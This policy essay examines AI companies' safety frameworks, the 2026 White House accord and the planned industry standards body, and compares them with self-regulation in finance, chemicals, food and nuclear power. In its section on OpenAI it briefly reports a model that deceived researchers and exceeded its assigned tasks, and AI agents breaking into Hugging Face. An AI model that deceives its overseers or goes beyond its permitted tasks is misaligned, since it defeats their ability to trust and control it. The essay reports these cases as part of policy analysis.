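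In November 2026 Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up research, because of what it expected from future models. The 2025 policy required at least Level 4 security at a broadly similar threshold, unless the company used its escape clause. The current policy instead requires a set of research and monitoring projects, and an outside review if Anthropic heavily redacts its risk report. Legislators could still adopt the stricter measure, which remains in the table, but neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act sets a security level.

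### The July 2026 review

In July 2026 NPR carried an interview about a review that found companies backing away from their safety commitments. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) attributes the review to the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group that also employs the lead author of the 2024 survey on AI safety measures.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on evidence that the institute's staff gathered up to 3 June from public documents and a questionnaire, which five of the companies returned. The evidence covers 37 topics, such as outside testing, whistleblower protection and risk governance. Seven outside specialists graded the companies in six areas, though not every specialist graded every area, and they could weight the topics as they saw fit. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI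 and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached danger thresholds. Reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost". In its main findings, the institute names the four companies but does not count the weakened commitments, and it also credits improvements, including Google DeepMind's wider list of dangers and the fuller frameworks that several companies had published.

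The grades depend heavily on who awarded them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several panel members share its concerns. The finding about pauses depends less on the panel, because anyone can compare the published versions. That finding fits Anthropic best. OpenAI had added an exception for rivals, but its framework still required it to halt development of a model with Critical abilities until it had specified adequate safeguards.

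WBUR said that the companies had "quietly" backed away. This is unfair to Anthropic, which announced its revision and explained its reasons at length. Axios printed a reply from only one company, Mistral, which is not one of the four. Mistral argued that the index penalises developers who publish their models' weights and leave customers to add their own controls.

### OpenAI's slowdown and the shelved model

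The index stopped collecting evidence two months before OpenAI faced the situation its halt clause was written for. On 7 August 2026, the company concluded that a forthcoming model called Astra might have Critical hacking ability. Its own AI agents had also recently broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and reward, for its latest models intended for release. The company also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

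The halt was partial. Some work on Astra already met the new security rules and continued, while much of the rest stayed paused until staff could move it to safer systems. The measures still brought what OpenAI called "great cost and delays", and it estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. At that rate, a company running $500 million worth of such work would spend another $100 million on monitoring. A year earlier, few people asking what was feasible would have expected a developer to accept such costs voluntarily.

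The company had other reasons to act. TechSpot pointed out that the announcement came just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders had threatened Senate action against companies that did not slow down. OpenAI also promised to revise its framework once a model had come close to the top threshold. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the company considered the original document, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack on their own. So OpenAI adopted burdensome safeguards while preparing to rewrite the text that outsiders would use to judge them.

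OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In tests, the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks, according to *The Wall Street Journal* (cited in Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). OpenAI had planned to launch it in October and expected a major improvement, especially on work without human help.

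OpenAI gave up a flagship launch because of test results, even though it had already paid to train the model. This is the best evidence against the view that developers drop safety standards whenever they become expensive. In November, OpenAI's statement *Managing frontier AI risk* said that stricter requirements were slowing the company's releases.

Two facts limit what this case shows. A replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November, so the company lost only weeks. Also, a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one. Customers would have complained about it, but they would hardly notice if a company left out Level 4 security.

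Outsiders also cannot see the standard that GPT-6.1 failed to meet. OpenAI's 2025 framework mentions deception as something alignment tests might look for but sets no pass mark, so they cannot tell how far the model fell short or whether its replacement met the same standard. However, OpenAI has agreed under an accord with the White House to hire an outside auditor.

### Cost or better evidence?

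Anthropic's revisions have mostly added less demanding commitments and loosened more demanding ones. The commitments it added, such as regular risk reports and a stronger role for the trust, take staff time and expose the company to criticism. The ones it made conditional could have stopped it from training or releasing models. A company that revised its framework only in response to evidence would sometimes tighten a demanding commitment and sometimes loosen a less demanding one. Anthropic has also slightly loosened one of its less demanding commitments. Since July 2026, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has required it to show completely unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, instead of to all staff with regular clearance. The company gave the sensitivity of the material and its own growth as reasons.

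In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its models had crossed a biological risk threshold, so it put ASL-3 safeguards in place as a precaution. By February 2026 the evidence on biological risk was still ambiguous, and the company listed that ambiguity among its reasons for restructuring the policy, because it made other companies and governments hard to persuade. The uncertainty was similar both times, but in 2025 the company adopted safeguards it was able to implement, and in 2026 it stopped promising ones it thought it could not. Better evidence about risk does not easily explain the difference, though the comparison is imperfect because Anthropic may need government help with the later safeguards.

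Anthropic kept all the protections it already had and retreated only from measures it had not yet tried. As with rules that legislatures drop, nobody will learn whether Level 4 security was feasible if no developer attempts it.

OpenAI's decisions in August and September suggest how clear evidence must be to outweigh cost. The company had a break-in by its own agents and test results that its staff could read for themselves. Anthropic had a laboratory trial on biological risk, but the results were unclear and the harm might never happen. A developer that waits for evidence as clear as OpenAI's will usually get it only after something has gone wrong, which is a poor way to manage dangers that may not allow a second attempt.

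The frameworks could also become much stricter if companies adopted one another's best practices. Stelling and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks and found that a company with all of its peers' best current practices would reach 51%, almost triple the median. At least one developer already follows each of those practices, so technical impossibility cannot explain why the others do not, though a practice may cost one company more than another. Anthropic now promises "a significant effort" to match any rival's better safeguard that it could adopt at similar or lower cost, but it does not promise to delay a model until it has done so.

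## Joint industry bodies and voluntary pledges

Anthropic said it could not commit alone to its strictest safeguards, because rivals might carry on without them. A joint arrangement could remove that obstacle if the rivals join and keep their word. Two such arrangements were taking shape in the United States in late 2026: an accord that six companies signed at the White House, and a standards body that three of those companies plan to run themselves.

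### The White House accord

President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now owns xAI) signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" on 29 September 2026. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes its four commitments. Each company will run internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment, during training and in use, for dangers such as hacking and biological and chemical threats. An internal team will make sure the controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess whether they do. A committee of independent directors will oversee the controls and both sets of checks, and will receive the auditors' reports.

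As in Illinois, the auditor would check only whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", not whether they are strong enough. None of the commitments makes a model's release depend on the audit's result.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the signatories met the administration's AI task force. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company agreed to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it would put the controls in place by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each must have "minimum internal standards" for those controls and will "aim" to have its board committee meet. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

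The White House did not say who writes the minimum standards. The word "internal" suggests that each company writes its own, and so does the accord's statement that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". In that case, there could be six different minimums, and an auditor would measure each company against its own.

The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it. The task force has no statutory authority either, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies that deceive consumers with promises they don't keep. The commission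 still has that power, so a signatory that falsely told the public it had an auditor would be taking a legal risk, though a company that quietly lowered its internal standard would be much harder to sue.

#### How much the accord adds

The accord requires less of some signatories than they had already promised. In mid-September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. Sam Altman said OpenAI, which he runs, would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). An auditor hired under the accord might get far less access.

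The accord probably changes more at Meta, which refused to sign the EU's code of practice in 2025. The main advantage of a joint pledge over a single company's framework is that it can bring reluctant companies up to a common minimum. But those companies also have to accept the text, and in this case Meta seems to have written it. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, pitched the idea to Trump at a state dinner and then drafted the accord. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, gives a similar account from a source familiar with the matter. Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

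The audit deadline also tests a complaint made by commenters in California in 2025, that AI auditing was immature. Six of the largest AI companies have now promised to hire auditors about three months after signing. They may find competent auditors more easily than the commenters expected, or they may hire whoever is available and ask little of them. If the companies disclose the scope of the audits, it should show which happened.

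### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The second arrangement began as a stricter proposal. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices stockbrokers. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes a body that would vet the most powerful models before release and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if they became too dangerous. Hassabis expected industry to provide most of the money, because the body would need top technical staff and enough computing power for large-scale tests.

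OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working with Google and Anthropic on the idea of an AI standards body. Other companies objected. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails and said the dispute was over "who writes them" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against the body (Gold, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, 2026). About two weeks later, Zuckerberg's company signed an accord that did not include one.

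Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted federal oversight, and the White House drafted an executive order. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese summary of reporting by the news site The Information, attributes the order's failure to public opposition from Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) says only that the order did not win enough support inside the administration. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further.

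The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that the companies had decided to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the group by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It is provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Its reported tasks are to support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, spell out how developers should carry out promises they have already made, and certify auditors. Certifying auditors would answer the complaint that they have no agreed standards, but the companies being audited would decide who is qualified to audit them.

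In late September, the date of the latest detailed reports, the working group was still considering candidates for chief executive and had not approached some of them. Its members had not agreed whether the authority should test models itself or leave that to the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which some thought lacked the resources. Nobody had explained how the authority would enforce anything.

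Its scope was also undecided. The authority would decide which models are advanced enough to need evaluation, and 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round. That weakens the cartel charge for now, since a rival outside the scheme bears none of its costs. The charge would be stronger if customers or legislators began to require the authority's approval, because three companies would then have set the standard that their competitors had to meet.

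Antitrust law is another obstacle to the strictest part of Hassabis's plan. The law usually lets competitors agree on how to test a product, but an agreement to hold products back looks much more like illegal collusion, even when the motive is safety. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. He is probably right about shared tests, but that is much less certain for a shared slowdown.

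Between July and September, the plan lost its public supervisor, and neither pre-release vetting nor the power to coordinate a slowdown was secure. According to the reports, the causes were politics and opposition from other companies. The reports contain no sign that anyone had found the original design technically unworkable.

### What FINRA has that the new body lacks

FINRA is a private organisation funded by the firms it oversees. But federal law generally requires firms that sell securities to the American public to belong to it. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel its members, and an expelled firm loses most of its business. It oversees more than 3,000 firms, so no single firm can easily threaten its existence by leaving.

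The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. It approves most of FINRA's rules before they take effect, hears appeals against its punishments and inspects its work. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because the Constitution limits how far a private body can use government power without supervision. An AI authority with no public supervisor would therefore struggle to gain compulsory powers later unless it first came under one.

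A self-regulator can be lax even under supervision. FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, ran the Nasdaq stock market in the 1990s, when dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. The economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported in 1994 that for 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks, dealers almost never used the odd eighths. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, when it could have been 12.5 cents, and investors paid the difference. In 1996 the SEC found that the association had been too close to the dealers and failed to enforce its own rules. The association agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better enforcement and to reduce the dealers' influence over its governance.

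The SEC had overseen the association for decades without stopping this, and it took two academics to expose it using publicly available price quotes. Outsiders have no similar record of what happens inside an AI developer. Once the problem was public, the SEC had the legal power to force a change, but no agency would have that power over the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

### Responsible Care

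Responsible Care, the chemical industry's best-known scheme, lacked both public supervision and real penalties. Canadian producers started it in 1985, the year after gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the main American trade association adopted it in 1988. Members had to accept principles and codes on matters such as pollution, accidents and the transport of chemicals. The association could expel a company that ignored them, but it is not known to have done so in the 1990s, and it did not require outside inspections.

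Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed about 3,600 plants, owned by some 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They took the emissions each plant had to report to the government, weighted them by toxicity, and compared the result with what they would expect from a plant of that size in the same industry. This let them test whether members were cleaner than similar non-members and whether they improved faster.

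Members started out dirtier than comparable companies and then improved more slowly than non-members. The industry as a whole became cleaner over the period, so an association that published only its members' totals could have reported success. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties.

Alternatively, the programme may have raised expectations for the whole industry and led non-members to improve too, which would hide some of its benefit. That could explain why members did no better than non-members, but opportunism better explains why they did worse. Suppose membership improves a company's reputation by an amount worth $2 million a year, and following the codes costs $1 million. A company that joins and follows the codes gains $1 million, while one that joins and ignores them gains $2 million. Following the codes would become the better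 choice if the association expelled more than half of the companies that ignored them before those companies gained anything. Without expulsions, the scheme is most attractive to companies with the worst reputations.

Later work by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger complicates the earlier findings. They studied plants between 1988 and 2001, using statistical methods to account for companies choosing whether to join. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants outside the programme. But their companion study found that membership reduced the likelihood of accidents by nearly 70%.

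An explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its own staff, whereas most of the harm from routine emissions falls on the neighbours. A pledge that spreads good practice may work well where companies already want the result. On that reasoning, joint AI pledges should do more to prevent model theft, or model misbehaviour that customers notice, than to prevent harm to people who aren't customers. The association made outside certification compulsory in the mid-2000s, after the years both pairs of researchers studied.

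### England's Responsibility Deal

England's Department of Health launched the Public Health Responsibility Deal in 2011, inviting food and drink companies, among others, to sign pledges on matters such as salt, calorie labels and alcohol. Industry representatives and health groups helped draw up the pledges, and each organisation chose which to sign. Signatories filed a plan and yearly progress reports but faced no penalty for failure. More than 700 organisations took part. Six health bodies, including the British Medical Association, initially refused to sign the alcohol part, partly because the government had ruled out discussing measures such as price.

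Cécile Knai, Mark Petticrew and colleagues at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine evaluated the scheme. They reviewed research on what improves people's diets and compared the food pledges with it. The pledges did not reflect the measures with the best evidence, which included price changes, limits on marketing and cuts in sugar. Companies had mostly pledged to provide information and change some recipes. The group found the same pattern in the alcohol pledges, which included plenty of labelling and awareness campaigns but nothing on price or on how easily people can buy alcohol.

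The researchers also read the companies' plans and progress reports to judge how much the deal had changed. They classified 37% of the food measures as clearly already under way and another 37% as possibly under way. That leaves about a quarter that the deal may have prompted. The estimate is rough, because many reports gave too little detail to judge and a company might have started early because it expected the deal.

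The evidence on salt depends less on what companies wrote. From 2003 to 2010 salt reduction was also voluntary, but a public body, the Food Standards Agency, set targets for different types of food, monitored progress and pressed companies that fell behind. Anthony Laverty and colleagues (2019) found that average daily salt intake fell in that period by 0.20 grams a year among men and 0.12 among women. Under the Responsibility Deal, from 2011 to 2014, it fell by 0.11 and 0.07 grams a year. The researchers estimated that the slowdown led to about 9,900 extra cases of cardiovascular disease and 1,500 of stomach cancer.

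Progress would probably have slowed somewhat anyway, since food companies presumably made the easiest cuts first. But the comparison suggests that it matters who sets the targets, even when they are voluntary. If the signatories of the White House accord each write their own minimum standards, the accord will resemble the Responsibility Deal more than the agency's salt programme.

The deal faded out after 2015, and Britain later ran a voluntary sugar reduction programme alongside a tax that charged producers more for sweeter drinks. Between 2015 and 2020, average sugar fell by about 46% in soft drinks covered by the tax, but by only 3.5% in foods under the voluntary programme, which had a target of 20%. Part of this gap exists because sweeteners can replace sugar more easily in lemonade than in a biscuit, where sugar also provides bulk, but that probably doesn't explain all of it.

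### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear power companies created a joint body with a better record, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They founded it in 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March of that year. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it.

Roughly every two years, INPO sends a team of specialists, some borrowed from other power companies, to each plant for about two weeks. They watch the staff at work, write a confidential report and rate the plant from 1 (best) to 5. Emergency shutdowns, a common measure of how smoothly a plant runs, fell from about seven a year at a typical reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s.

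INPO cannot take all the credit for this. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, tightened its own supervision after the accident, and companies had a financial reason to avoid shutdowns. King and Lenox compared members with non-members in the chemical industry, but researchers cannot do the same for INPO because every operator joined. The main evidence is *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a detailed history for which the political scientist Joseph Rees interviewed people throughout the industry.

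Rees took his title from the condition he thought most important, which was executives' belief after Three Mile Island that another serious accident at any plant could close them all. This gave each executive a reason to care about the worst-run plants. INPO used this concern by presenting the ratings at a yearly meeting of chief executives, where the head of a poorly rated plant had to face the others. The industry's joint insurer also considered the ratings when setting premiums. Power companies mostly served separate regions and did not compete for customers, so they lost little by sharing what they knew.

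The regulator mattered too. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then told the company's board that the plant was an embarrassment to the industry and the nation, and this peer pressure forced out the company's two top executives in 1988.

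| Scheme | Do companies have to join? | Public supervision | What happens to a company that falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | No | A task force without statutory powers | Nothing specified |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Undecided | None planned | Not yet set out |
| FINRA | Yes, by law | SEC approves rules and reviews punishments | Fines, suspension or expulsion |
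| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Only to belong to the trade association | None | Expulsion in theory |
| Responsibility Deal | No | Health department collected reports | No penalty |
| INPO | No, but all operators do | NRC regulates the same plants | Pressure from other executives, dearer insurance |

AI developers share some of the nuclear companies' sense of common fate, since a disaster caused by one could bring strict rules for all. But they lack most of the other conditions. They compete for the same customers, and the methods they would have to discuss in a candid safety review are often their most valuable secrets. No federal agency licenses their models or can close a laboratory as the NRC closed Peach Bottom. The commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill saw similar differences between nuclear power and offshore drilling. It still recommended an INPO-style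 institute for drilling, backed by a stronger regulator and separate from the industry's lobbying association. Oil companies set up their safety centre inside that association in 2011.

INPO's confidentiality lets operators speak more freely, but it also keeps the public from knowing when reviewers have missed something. By 2002 acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor at Davis-Besse in Ohio, and neither INPO nor the NRC had caught it. The White House accord also keeps reviews private, by sending auditors' reports to a committee of the board, but it lacks the rival executives who read INPO's ratings and a regulator who could act.

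### Whether a pledge prevents a law or prepares for one

A weak pledge could do harm by making people content to go without a law. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz (2019) tested this with experiments on three groups that can push for environmental rules: voters, activists and government officials. Participants read about an industry and the rules the government might impose on it. The researchers randomly varied whether companies had already taken modest voluntary steps, so any difference in support for the rules came from those steps.

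Modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter government regulation, especially when every company in the industry had joined. Even activists and officials responded this way, though they know the subject better than most voters and might be expected to recognise a token gesture. But participants were reacting to short descriptions, with no campaigner arguing that the programme was inadequate. The experiments also concerned environmental regulation, with which people have decades of experience.

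David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein (2019) found a similar effect in government policy. Across six experiments, people became less supportive of a carbon tax when they could also choose a mild measure that enrolled households in green energy by default. The effect disappeared when the researchers told participants how little the mild measure would achieve and played down the economic cost of the tax. If that carries over to AI, reporters and legislators could limit how much the accord weakens support for a law by stating plainly what the accord's auditors will not check.

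The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett (2000) modelled companies that volunteer just enough to make a campaign for a law not worth its cost. Suppose a law would deliver 8 units of safety, each worth $10 million to the public, and a campaign to pass it would cost $30 million. The public would gain $50 million after paying for the campaign. If the industry volunteers 5 units first, a law would add only 3, worth $30 million, which is no more than the campaign would cost, so the public has no reason to campaign. The public still gains $50 million, because it doesn't pay for a campaign, and the industry avoids providing the last 3 units.

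In this version, pre-empting a law hurts nobody, provided the industry delivers what it promised. If companies deliver 2 units while everyone believes they have delivered 5, the public gets only $20 million. A law would then have been worth $60 million more, twice the cost of the campaign, but nobody knows to campaign for it. So the accord's effect on the public depends heavily on whether the auditors' findings reach anyone who could campaign or legislate. The calculation also leaves out risk. A missing unit of protection against a catastrophe may be worth far more than the units before it.

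Supporters of pledges see them as a first step towards laws or standards. The accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" in time, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Zuckerberg told reporters that "this is a start". Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord in many ways a positive step towards a self-regulatory standard. In Britain, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the government's AI Security Institute, takes a similar approach. It aims to help developers establish good practice that could later inform formal standards, without imposing requirements on them.

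Voluntary AI commitments have already become law once, when California made developers' safety frameworks compulsory. But the law left out audits, which few companies had adopted voluntarily. Pledges can make it easier to pass a law that requires the same things. Britain's sugar tax, however, was much stricter than the promises that preceded it, and its supporters could point to how little those promises had achieved.

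Duball reports that the accord is, for now, a substitute for federal legislation, which Trump still opposes and on which Congress is deadlocked. The same article quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who wants legal liability and regulation instead. Trump opposed new rules before the accord existed, so it did not cause his opposition, but it gives undecided members of Congress a reason to wait.

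The accord could also change the arguments companies can use against an audit law. If all six signatories have working auditors in 2027, a trade association can no longer say that the largest developers cannot find any, but it can say that a law is unnecessary because the audits already happen. Legislators could respond by asking to see the auditors' reports. If a signatory refused, nobody outside the company could assess the audits it was relying on.

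## Procedures meant to keep strict options open

Officials who cannot check whether a measure is workable can still decide who has to prove it, which companies' practices count as evidence, and what happens if nobody agrees. Environmental and workplace regulators have used such procedures for about half a century. The procedures have preserved some strict rules that regulators would probably have dropped after an ordinary consultation, but each has also failed in ways that matter for AI.

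### Who has to prove feasibility

American law requires OSHA's limits on toxic substances to protect workers "to the extent feasible". In 1981 the Supreme Court read "feasible" as "capable of being done", so OSHA does not have to show that the benefits of a limit exceed its costs. Lower courts distinguish technological from economic feasibility. The leading case on both is *United Steelworkers v. Marshall* (1980), in which the lead industry challenged OSHA's 1978 limit of 50 micrograms of lead per cubic metre of air.

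The judges require OSHA to first show a reasonable possibility that the typical firm can install controls that meet the limit in most of its operations. The equipment need not exist yet, as long as someone has conceived it and could plausibly refine it before the deadline. OSHA must also estimate the cost and show that it probably won't threaten the industry's existence or competitive structure, even if some marginal firms close. Judges then presume that the rule is feasible, and a company that disagrees must prove that it isn't. In a later case about lead exposure, the D.C. Circuit (1991) noted that a company can avoid a penalty by showing that it has reduced exposure as far as it feasibly can.

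The lead rule went far beyond industry practice at the time. In 1977 more than 61% of workers in lead smelting were breathing air with over 200 micrograms of lead per cubic metre, according to *Scientists, Engineers, and the Burdens of Occupational Exposure*. The judges upheld the limit for primary smelters, which process ore, largely because OSHA had given those smelters ten years to reach it.

The D.C. Circuit (2017) applied the same test to silica, a dust that scars the lungs. Foundries argued that exposure varied too unpredictably for any firm to be sure of complying. The judges replied that a typical firm had to comply only in most operations, most of the time. In hydraulic fracturing, most firms were far from complying, and the industry said no controls could bring them into compliance. The judges held that OSHA "is not bound to the technological status quo". OSHA had allowed the industry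 five years, and the inventor of one control had testified that it took only three years to develop.

OSHA can still take many years to meet its share of the burden of proof. The judges in *Marshall* sent the lead limit back to the agency for several industries. OSHA (1989) found the limit feasible in eight of the nine sectors it reconsidered, but too expensive for foundries that work with metals other than iron. OSHA's *Occupational Exposure to Lead; Nonferrous Foundries* (1990) then set a looser limit of 75 micrograms per cubic meter of air for foundries with fewer than 20 employees. OSHA (1995), issued 17 years after the original rule, gave makers of brass and bronze ingots the same looser limit and six years to meet it.

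*Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that OSHA's standards took more than seven years on average, and that the slowest took 19. In 1989 the agency tried to save time by updating its limits for hundreds of chemicals in one rule. An appeals court threw the rule out, ruling that OSHA had to assess risk and feasibility separately for each chemical, as the Center for Progressive Reform's *Why OSHA Can't Regulate* recounts.

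A finding of infeasibility can also stay in force after the facts behind it have changed. In 1978 OSHA wrote that the air levels needed to keep workers' blood lead below 40 micrograms per 100 grams were "clearly infeasible in the foreseeable future". The Synergist's *Getting the Lead Out* (2016) argued that the foreseeable future of 1978 was over and that OSHA should reassess, but the federal air limit is still 50 micrograms per cubic meter. California cut its own to 10 in 2025. An expiry date on each finding would have forced OSHA to review it.

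Under the *Marshall* test, an AI regulator that wanted to require pre-release audits would have to show that a typical large developer could probably get an audit by the deadline. It would not have to prove that every developer could, or that enough auditors already existed.

### Judging by the best performer

In the United States, the D.C. Circuit lets OSHA treat a limit as feasible for a whole industry even if only the most advanced plants have met it, and only in some operations some of the time. Experts suggested that OSHA could work faster by basing its whole analysis on industry best practice, but one of them noted that this would require a change in the law, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *GAO Says OSHA Takes Too Long to Develop Safety Standards* (2012).

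The European Union already regulates factories and power plants this way. Its Industrial Emissions Directive requires "best available techniques", meaning the most effective techniques a sector can use under economically and technically viable conditions. A Commission office in Seville convenes a working group for each industry, with members from national governments, companies and environmental organisations. Plants report their emissions and equipment in questionnaires, and the group identifies what the well-performing plants do and the range of emissions they achieve. National governments then vote on the conclusions before the Commission adopts them. After adoption, existing plants normally have four years to get within the range.

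This changes what an objector has to argue. A company that calls a limit impossible must explain why a similar plant already meets it.

The limits for large power plants led to a long dispute over who had supplied the evidence. Greenpeace reported in 2015 that 183 of the working group's 352 members worked for the regulated companies or their lobby groups, and that some of them sat in national delegations. It also said the draft limits for coal plants were weaker than China's. Operators had filled in the questionnaires, so the companies that would have to match the best results were also reporting them. But large plants must measure their main pollutants continuously and report them to the authorities, which limits how much an operator can hide.

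Coal companies complained that the limits were too strict, and German lignite producers argued that the data did not support the upper limit on nitrogen oxides, 175 milligrams per cubic metre for existing plants. Eight countries, including Germany and Poland, voted against the package in April 2017, and it passed with barely the required 65% of the EU's population. Poland sued, and in 2021 an EU court annulled the decision because the Commission had used the wrong voting rules. The court left the limits in force while the Commission adopted them again. Industry had half the seats but could not stop the rule, because governments cast the votes.

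Industry had more success when local authorities used the ranges to set limits in permits. The Commission later found that at least three-quarters of permits used the most lenient value in the range. A 2024 amendment required authorities to set the strictest limit a plant can achieve, and required the operator to analyse whether the plant can meet the strict end of the range.

For AI, this approach would collect each developer's best practice and make it the starting point for all of them. Stelling and colleagues' comparison of safety frameworks suggests that this alone would demand far more than most companies now promise. But the approach can't require a measure that no developer has tried, such as security strong enough to stop states from stealing a model's weights. It also gives the leading developer a reason to do less, or reveal less, if its rivals would gain from looking ordinary.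 The *Marshall* test lets a regulator go further, because it requires only that someone has conceived of the technology.

### A public-interest group with a seat

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed tripartism. A public-interest group would get all the information the regulator has, a seat whenever the regulator negotiates with a company, and the same power as the regulator to sue the company. When the company claimed that a rule was infeasible, the group, which has no stake in leniency, would hear the claim and could challenge it before the regulator gave way. Campaign groups had none of these rights when developers met the drafters of the EU's code of practice.

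Regulators have mostly tried parts of the idea. Trade unions played a similar role in the 1977 hearings on lead. According to The Synergist, the Steelworkers led for the labour movement, and the United Auto Workers brought panels of union leaders and ordinary workers to testify. The unions had their own money, and their members knew which controls the plants had never installed. Few campaign groups have comparable sources inside AI companies.

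California's utilities regulator pays consumer groups that contribute substantially to its decisions, and the utilities recover the money from their customers. The groups get paid only afterwards, so they need enough money to cover their own costs until then. The regulator they criticise also decides how much their contribution was worth.

A company can also capture the third party. The group may come to depend on the company for money or access to models, and its staff may hope for jobs there. Ayres and Braithwaite answered that the group's seat should be contestable, so that a rival can replace a group that has grown too friendly with the company. The company would then have to win over likely successors too.

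Requiring more than one group to agree that a measure is infeasible helps only if the groups judge independently. Suppose the regulator and the public-interest group each have a 30% chance of accepting a false claim of infeasibility. If their errors are independent, the chance that both accept it is 9%. If both rely on the same figures from the company, they will tend to make the same mistake, and the chance stays close to 30%. A third group reading the same figures would add little. Access to the underlying evidence therefore matters more than adding groups, and developers will resist it because it exposes trade secrets to more people.

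Ayres and Braithwaite also recognised the opposite danger, that a zealous group might push for punishment when cooperation would work better. Giving such a group a seat but no veto reduces that risk.

### Ranking by effect before discussing cost

Most feasibility screens consider a measure's benefits and difficulties at the same time, so a proposal that sounds hard may be dropped before anyone estimates how much good it would do. One remedy is to have outside experts rank the options by effect before developers submit costs and evidence. The decision-maker then publishes every option it drops, with the reason and any dissent.

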